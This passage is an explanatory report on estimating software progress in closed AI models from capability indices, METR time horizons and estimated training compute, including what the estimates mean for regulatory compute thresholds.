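# Estimating algorithmic progress in closed AI models from capability trends and estimated training compute

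## What is being estimated, and why monitors want it

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, not counting improvements in chips. Researchers usually express it as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, training a model to today's level of ability will take a third as much computation in one year and a ninth as much in two. Developers of the leading models don't publish how much computation they used or how much their methods have improved, so outsiders estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how fast capability rises, estimate how fast computation rises, and attribute the remaining capability gains to better methods.

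The name "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because better training data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Anson Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, suspects that data account for most of the improvement. "Software gain" is a safer label for the yearly factor, because it covers both algorithms and data.

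### Training, testing and what gets counted

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a short word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Then, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success. Running the finished model is called inference. It also uses computation, and much more when the model reasons at length before answering.

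The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is to say one addition or multiplication. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation for training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Estimates for reinforcement learning need extra terms because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from.

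Capability is harder to put into numbers. Researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and often merge many of them into a single index. Estimation is possible because capability rises with compute in a fairly regular way, described by scaling laws. If methods and data stay the same, each tenfold increase in training compute brings a similar improvement. Going from 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP helps about as much as going from 1e24 to 1e25, but takes a tenth as much additional compute. Researchers therefore use the logarithm of compute, which turns every tenfold increase into an equal step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into an index and finds that scores rise roughly in a straight line against log training compute.

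The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the parameter values), size, data and training compute private. Open-weight developers let anyone download the weights, and open-source ones add training code and data. But only two of the 41 open-weight and open-source releases checked in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) met the Foundation Model Transparency Index's criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. Some of the others gave a compute budget or a count of GPU-hours (hours of work by an AI chip) but too little detail on the method. Outsiders therefore often have to estimate compute even for the models they use as a reference.

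None of the 41 met the criterion on overlap between training data and test data either. If the training data contains the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination, a model can score well by recall, and the index goes up without a matching gain in ability. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, distorts the compute estimate because the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using about 3% of the compute.

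### The accounting identity

Suppose that better methods make each FLOP worth three times what it was worth a year ago. A training run of 1e25 FLOP then achieves what 3e25 FLOP would have achieved with last year's methods, and researchers describe it as having an effective compute of 3e25. Growth in effective compute is a product of two factors:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute × software gain

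*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that cheaper hardware gives about 1.5x more computation per dollar each year and that rising investment contributes a further factor of about 2.5, so training compute grows roughly 4x a year. Better algorithms contribute at least another 3x, which brings combined growth to a conservative 10x or so a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 2x to 6x, which would imply combined growth of 10x to 30x.

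Both calculations start from a software gain that somebody has already estimated. Someone monitoring closed models has to go the other way and solve for it. Effective compute is not observable, but a capability score is, and the compute slope k (how far the score rises per unit of log training compute when methods and data stay the same) converts one into the other:

log(software gain) = (yearly rise in score ÷ k) − log(growth of training compute)

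Suppose the best score rises by 10 points in a year, and a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 5 points. The year's rise then corresponds to two tenfold increases, or 100x in effective compute. If training compute grew 5x that year, the software gain is 100 ÷ 5 = 20x.

The software gain is not measured directly. It is calculated as a residual, so it includes any error in the other terms. If training compute actually grew 6x, the estimate drops from 20x to about 17x. If one of the ten points came from leaked test questions, it drops from 20x to about 13x. An error in the slope, k, has a larger effect because k is in an exponent. If k is 6 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 5, the same data give about 9x, so a 20% error in k more than halves the estimate. Anything that raises scores but is left out of the compute estimate also counts as software, including longer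 reasoning at inference and unrecorded post-training.

Real estimates are fragile in the same way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this rearrangement to time horizons, which measure capability by the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its central estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval, converted from logarithms, of about 2x to 37x.

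### Where the method comes from

Hernandez and Brown (2020) had a much easier job in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* because they ran the training themselves, so they could count the operations and didn't have to infer progress from a residual. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as a fixed target and retrained newer designs until each one reached it. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Over the same period, the original Moore's law trend in hardware would have given an 11-fold improvement.

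Nobody can rerun seven years of large language models in this way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, therefore turned to published results, and theirs became the reference estimate for language models. They gathered over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. The score was perplexity, which falls as a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. They began with a known scaling law,

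L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants to fit. They then replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow by a constant percentage each year, as if every model became somewhat larger and better fed merely by being newer. Fitting the equation to the data yields those two growth rates, and because compute is proportional to N times D, the rates add up to the growth of effective compute.

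The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8x a year, which most people round to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Anson Ho's later table, which uses updated data, lists an interval of 1.5x to 64x a year for the same study.

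More compute contributed more than better algorithms did. Extrapolating the trend in algorithms from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000x, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. A second analysis used Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds to the result, and attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000x figure because nothing in their dataset directly showed a gain of that size. They also noted that researchers had tended to introduce better methods and bigger models at the same time, which makes the two hard to separate statistically.

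The 3x figure is still widely cited, but it describes an earlier period. Its data end in 2023, and it excludes post-training by design, so it doesn't reflect the reasoning models that came later. It measures progress in predicting text, whereas today's indices measure how well models answer questions and complete tasks. Estimating it also required published parameter counts and dataset sizes, which developers of closed models withhold.

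### Frontier progress, catch-up progress and the algorithmic share

People use "algorithmic progress" for at least two rates, which Scher (2025) separates most clearly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Frontier progress concerns capabilities that no model has yet, and is how much improved methods raise the best level reached, given how fast compute is growing.

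Catch-up progress and frontier progress differ in practice, though one number would describe both if better methods cut the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability and every developer had them. A developer who is catching up knows from the start that the goal is reachable, and can train on the outputs of the model that got there first. This training, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to match the teacher but does not by itself let anyone surpass the best existing model, so it speeds up catch-up progress far more than frontier progress. Returns to compute may also diminish at the frontier, in which case better methods would matter more there, though Scher is unsure how strongly this applies to practical tasks.

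Catch-up progress and frontier progress also differ in how directly one can observe them. Catch-up progress can be estimated from release dates, scores and compute estimates. Estimating frontier progress requires knowing how good a model would have been if somebody had spent this year's compute on last year's methods. No developer runs that experiment at full scale, so frontier progress has to be inferred from the slope of a trend. It is still the quantity needed to forecast what next year's largest models will do, or how far capability would keep rising if compute stopped growing. It also matters to the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement.

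The algorithmic share is the percentage of a rise in capability that remains after subtracting the part due to extra compute, so it depends on how much compute grew. In the invented example above, the 5x growth in compute accounts for 3.5 of the 10 points, which leaves an algorithmic share of 65%. If compute had stayed constant while methods improved by the same 20x, the score would have risen by only 6.5 points, but the share would have been 100%.

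Knowing that software drives "most" of AI progress is very little help in working out whether the yearly factor is 3x or 30x. The 2024 study's preferred equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, yet the share of improvement due to algorithms varies widely. It is about 41% between a recurrent network of 2012 and a later type of 2016, but about 5% between an early transformer (the design behind today's language models) of 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. The share can even exceed 100%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and still beats it on a range of benchmarks. If so, software accounted for all of the improvement and also made up for the reduction in compute.

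### What happens to a compute threshold

Much of the practical interest in these numbers comes from rules that apply to models based on their training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as already in force. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a much stricter international agreement under which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and monitor all large clusters of AI chips. Compute is attractive for this purpose because it is hard to hide, as training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

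Software gains undermine both kinds of rule. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, the regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering it. Barnett argues that the requirement eventually drops so far that small clusters outside the monitoring system are enough. The paper quotes estimates that the required compute falls by 3x to 60x a year.

The two ends of that range have very different consequences for a regulator. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 1e26 FLOP, and a capability needs exactly that much compute today.

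| Software gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it needs only 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3e25 | 1.1e25 | 25 months |
| 10x | 1e25 | 1e24 | 12 months |
| 60x | 1.7e24 | 2.8e22 | 7 months |

The middle row is Anson Ho's best guess for software progress with post-training included, and his 80% interval is 2x to 50x. At 3x a year, a regulator who revisits the threshold every two years has to cut it by a factor of nine to keep covering the same capability. At 60x a year the factor is 3,600, and a training run using less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute could reach that capability.

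Catch-up figures are the relevant ones here because the rule concerns the least compute anyone needs to reproduce an existing capability. The two ends of the quoted range measure different things. The 3x is probably too low for this purpose because it comes from the 2024 study of pre-training, which leaves out post-training. The 60x is the higher of two results that Scher drew from models from 2023 to 2025, and his overall estimate is nearer 20x. Extending any such rate over two years also assumes that the savings continue down to very small training runs, and Ho and colleagues said that their work gave no compelling evidence of that.

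How fast the threshold erodes also depends on whether the rule allows large models to be built. If the rule only requires developers to report large models, others can distil from them, so the full catch-up rate applies. An effective prohibition would prevent the first large model with the dangerous capability, so developers of smaller models could not distil that capability from it. Catch-up rates from recent years, when there were many large models to distil from, would then overstate how fast the threshold erodes.

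Even with a perfect estimate of the software gain, a regulator could not fully judge the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed threat to such rules but also lists other gaps. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute, and extra inference can make a model more capable without further training.

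## Choosing a measure of capability

Calculating the software gain starts with a yearly rise in some capability score, but no single benchmark can measure that rise for long. A benchmark separates models only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum, within one to three years, and in some cases within months.

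A benchmark's floor can be lower than the score expected from random guessing. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, but Epoch AI measured 13% to 15% for three older open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Those models often gave their answers in the wrong format and got no credit. The ceiling can also be below 100%, because even a perfect model can lose points to mistakes in the answer key.

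A model can also score very differently on two benchmarks in the same subject. GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, scores 78% on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. A monitor can't judge the model's mathematical ability from either score alone, but can estimate it fairly well from both because FrontierMath is much harder.

### Stitching benchmarks together

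*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues built their capability index, turns this idea into an equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

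The approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Not every model has to be run on every benchmark, as long as the sets of models overlap. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, after dropping any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the actual scores by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in capability with either one is a finding that the method did not assume.

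The equation allows many scales, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available score rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

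Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the WinoGrande scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year. Using data as of September 2026, Epoch AI gets a similar rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI explains that only the differences between models' ECI values are meaningful.

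The most questionable assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues checked it by comparing predicted and actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The prediction errors varied by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. One number therefore works well for tracking the broad trend, but less well for ranking two models from different developers.

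### Placing a model from two scores

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the parameters of two benchmarks that happen to have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, has a shallow slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a steeper one of 0.21. Suppose that a new model scores 65% on WeirdML and 60% on ARC-AGI. Turning the equation round gives the capability that each score p implies:

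C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

From WeirdML: 145.4 + 0.62 / 0.08 = 153.1

From ARC-AGI: 145.4 + 0.41 / 0.21 = 147.3

The two results are almost six points apart, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. With the benchmark parameters fixed, the capability that minimises the squared errors on the two benchmarks is 148.1. A model at that level should score 55% on WeirdML and 64% on ARC-AGI. This estimate is much closer to the ARC-AGI result because, in this range, a one-point change in capability changes the predicted ARC-AGI score by about 5 percentage points and the WeirdML score by only 2.

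That sensitivity disappears near the ceiling. A model with 98% on ARC-AGI would have an index value of 163.9, and a model with 99% would have 167.3. One percentage point, which could be a single badly worded question, corresponds to over three index points there, or about three months of progress, compared with 0.2 index points in the middle of the range. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment. Very new benchmarks have the opposite problem. Nearly all models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard such benchmarks are.

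### Time horizons

An index value is abstract, and many people prefer a measure with a natural unit. The most widely used is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

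*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt over a hundred tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the index, to predict the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

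A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon can still fail some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer would finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

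Ho and colleagues linked the two measures. They fitted a straight line from index capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models for which METR had results, and kept the others for validation. The conversion, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that the index accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizon. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For individual models the conversion is only approximate. It gives GPT-5 about 180 minutes against METR's 137, and GPT-4 under 4 minutes against a measured 5.4.

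Under the formula, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19 units of capability, which takes about four months at 0.55 units a year. (The paper's main text gives five months, but its footnote works out to four.) Epoch AI's rule of thumb when it launched the ECI was similar, at about 5 ECI points per doubling.

The horizon also has a ceiling. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and very few of its tasks are that long. Mythos Preview was still the latest entry at the start of September, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. A monitor could convert index values into horizons beyond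 16 hours, but it would have no reliable measurements to check them against.

Even below the ceiling, the growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, lists a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards. That is roughly 10x growth a year, compared with 3.3x at the original seven-month rate. Anyone who calculates software gains from a horizon trend has to choose a period first, and the choice can double the rise in log horizon.

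### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The dependence on the starting date could mean that progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the earlier data only and checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

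Capability growth accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

Earlier analyses also found a break in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, and Ho and colleagues found a similar near-doubling in the growth rate of their own index. But these studies share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm the break. Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time. The April 2026 report is better evidence because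 it tests predictions on later data and includes measures built in different ways.

WeirdML V2 is the more interesting result for measuring general progress, because the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, which are ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can reliably check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or long-term planning, and an index made mostly of maths and code would miss the difference. WeirdML V2 also involves code, but it allows a model only five submissions and no external tools, a setting that developers have not focused on. However, the evidence is weak because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

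Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they show whether a model is unusually good at maths for its general level, but not whether models are improving faster at maths than at everything else.

The scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrate how benchmarks differ in the room they leave to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room for improvement on that test. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software work done through a command line, leaves much more. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, lists Astra at 57.7% on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 37.3%. Later models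 can therefore gain far more on the software test than on the mathematics test, whatever the true rates of progress in the two subjects.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

The scale used to report capability can completely change what a monitor concludes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms increase the effective compute of both, but it grows faster for the developer that keeps raising its spending. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

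In this example, two models start 10 ECI points apart, and each later improves by 20 points. The benchmark scores come from the ARC-AGI parameters above. The horizons are based on an assumed doubling for every 5 points and an invented starting value of two hours for the weaker model.

| Measure | At first | After both gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 145 and 155 | 165 and 175 |
| Benchmark score | 48% and 88% | 98.4% and 99.8% |
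| Weaker model's errors for each error by the stronger | 4.4 | 8 |
| Time horizon | 2 and 8 hours | 32 and 128 hours |

All four rows compare the same two models. The weaker model has almost caught up on the benchmark, but the gap on the index is unchanged. The gap in hours has grown from 6 to 96, and the weaker model makes more mistakes relative to the stronger one than it did before.

Which row matters depends on what the user wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Success can't exceed 100%, so this engineer sees less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and keeps benefiting from the stronger model. Reliability can also be measured with or without an upper limit. A percentage stops at 100%, but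 people who run critical systems count "nines" (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%), and that count has no limit. Under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

To estimate software gains, a monitor needs a scale on which each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon come close to this. A percentage score would make software progress appear to slow as models approached 100%, even if methods were improving as fast as ever. Percentages are still the better choice for a regulator who wants to know whether small models can now do a specific dangerous task well enough.

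### What to fix in advance

It is better to write these choices down before seeing the data, because a monitor who makes them afterwards can get a wide range of answers. The first choice is the set of benchmarks, which defines what the index measures. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. The set also determines the weights, sometimes arbitrarily. If somebody splits one benchmark into two similar halves, the method of Ho and colleagues counts it twice. Developers can also train towards well-known tests, which is a reason to include some that they don't publicise.

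Another choice is whether to track only models that set a record or all major releases. Records suit the study of frontier progress, but they depend on luck as well as ability. Claude Fable 5 set one in June 2026 with an ECI of 162.5, only 0.8 points above the previous best, and its 90% interval is more than six points wide. A burst of releases can also look like faster progress, because each release is another chance to set a record. In its April 2026 report, Epoch tested record-setters, the main numbered releases of three developers, and two daily series, and its broad conclusions held for all of them. Measuring catch-up progress requires a different selection, because it depends on models that reach an old capability level with less compute and don't set records.

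The test setup can affect a model's score more than a year of progress does. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, using software called a harness to connect the model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%, for $19,000 instead of $26,000. Smaller differences in setup matter too. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and suspects that different settings explain the gap.

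The monitor also has to fix how much inference compute each model may use. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 3 ECI points above the standard versions, and Pro versions set five of the nine ECI records from June 2025 to June 2026. A series of records therefore shifts towards models that use more inference compute, which inflates the estimated software gain.

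Finally, the monitor should name the edition of the index. On version 4.1.1 of an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. On the edition in use a few days after Astra's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both a score of 53. Joining the two editions into one series would make Astra appear to have got worse within days. METR has also moved to a larger set of tasks and, in March 2026, corrected a statistical mistake that affected its published horizons. Epoch refits the whole ECI whenever it adds results, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch has also replaced its least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. In its table with data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

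Shifts in the scores of weak, old models can cause larger errors, because researchers use these models to estimate the compute slope k. Meta's original LLaMA family, for example, came in several sizes. The smallest and largest were 17.5 ECI points apart in the December table and 13.8 in the September one. (The December table also included models from before 2023, which may account for part of the change.) The two models' training compute did not change, so k is about a fifth lower with the September scores. In the invented example from the previous section, that reduction would raise the estimated software gain from 20x to about 70x a year. A monitor should therefore keep a dated copy of the data behind every estimate and, when moving to a new edition, recalculate the earlier years' estimates as well as adding the new year's.

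## Estimating the training compute of a closed model

Benchmark scores for closed models are public, but outsiders have to estimate training compute from whatever the developer reveals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a large public database of AI models, describes three methods. Researchers can count operations from the size of the model and its training data, multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, or infer compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because estimates from chips usually involve a guess about how much of their maximum speed the chips reached. Its main figure for each model covers pre-training, including the pre-training of any existing model the developer built on. The database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

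### Counting operations

This method uses the first section's approximation of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. During training, the software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. If a developer trains on the same data twice, every token counts twice.

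Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters are active in processing any one token. The formula should include only the active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, takes 1.2e25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, but someone who knew only the total parameter count would calculate 1.2e26.

The approximation itself causes much smaller errors. For the original 2017 transformer, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0e18 FLOP. The approximation gives 9.6e18, over a third more, mostly because it counts 62 million parameters in lookup tables that take almost no computation.

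Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so at most its token count is unknown. Developers of closed models publish neither number. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the size or architecture of GPT-6 Astra. He did talk about the hardware, which is typical, since companies like to boast about their clusters.

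### Counting chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. OpenAI reported training ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 peaks at 1.25e14 FLOP per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

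GPT-6 Astra's training compute is harder to estimate. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run so far and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying the hardware was Grace Blackwell NVLink72. The article's headline refers to 100,000 GPUs, but its text refers to 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so a monitor who used the rack figure would overestimate the compute 72-fold. Brockman's statement to Stratechery was clearly about GPUs.

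A GPU of this type peaks at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. This table is based on exactly 100,000 GPUs. The length of the run, the utilisation and the number format are also assumptions, because OpenAI has not disclosed them.

| Length of run | Utilisation | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30% | 16-bit | 3.9e26 |
| 90 days | 40% | 16-bit | 7.8e26 |
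| 180 days | 50% | 16-bit | 1.9e27 |
| 180 days | 50% | 8-bit | 3.9e27 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest. Run length contributes a factor of 3, the number format a factor of 2, and utilisation a factor of 1.7. The true range is wider, because "more than 100,000" sets no upper limit on the number of GPUs, and OpenAI may have used fewer for part of the run. It is also unclear whether "training run" includes reinforcement learning, and so whether these figures cover post-training.

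The number format also affects what counts as software progress. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. When a developer switches to 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips can perform up to twice as many operations, and Epoch's database records an increase in compute. The switch could just as reasonably be called a better training method and counted as software progress. A monitor can follow either convention but has to apply it to every model in the comparison.

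### How long a run can last

The length of a training run is hard to infer from release dates and documentation. OpenAI lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, about four months before its release. Some training must have happened after that date, but the run may have started long before it, with recent text added towards the end.

The length of a training run also has an economic limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later, with better chips and methods, would have a better model by the same date. It finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020.

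The central figure follows from a short calculation. Let g be the combined yearly growth of hardware performance per dollar and of software, in natural logarithms. A run of L years that ends on a fixed date delivers effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), because an earlier start means older chips and methods. This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms:

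g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.4, so L = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The limit therefore depends on the software gain, which is what the monitor wants to estimate. At a software gain of 10x a year, the same formula gives 4.6 months. A monitor who assumes a nine-month run and then arrives at a 10x gain should consider a shorter run, which means less compute and an even larger gain. The limit also isn't strict. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 6 to 14 months, and a developer can add new chips partway through a run.

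### Why compute inferred from benchmarks is no use here

When there is hardly any information about a closed model's hardware, size or data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores, a method called imputation. Researchers collect models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They look up the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score, and use results from many benchmarks to improve the estimate. The estimate is the compute a model of ordinary efficiency would have needed to get those scores.

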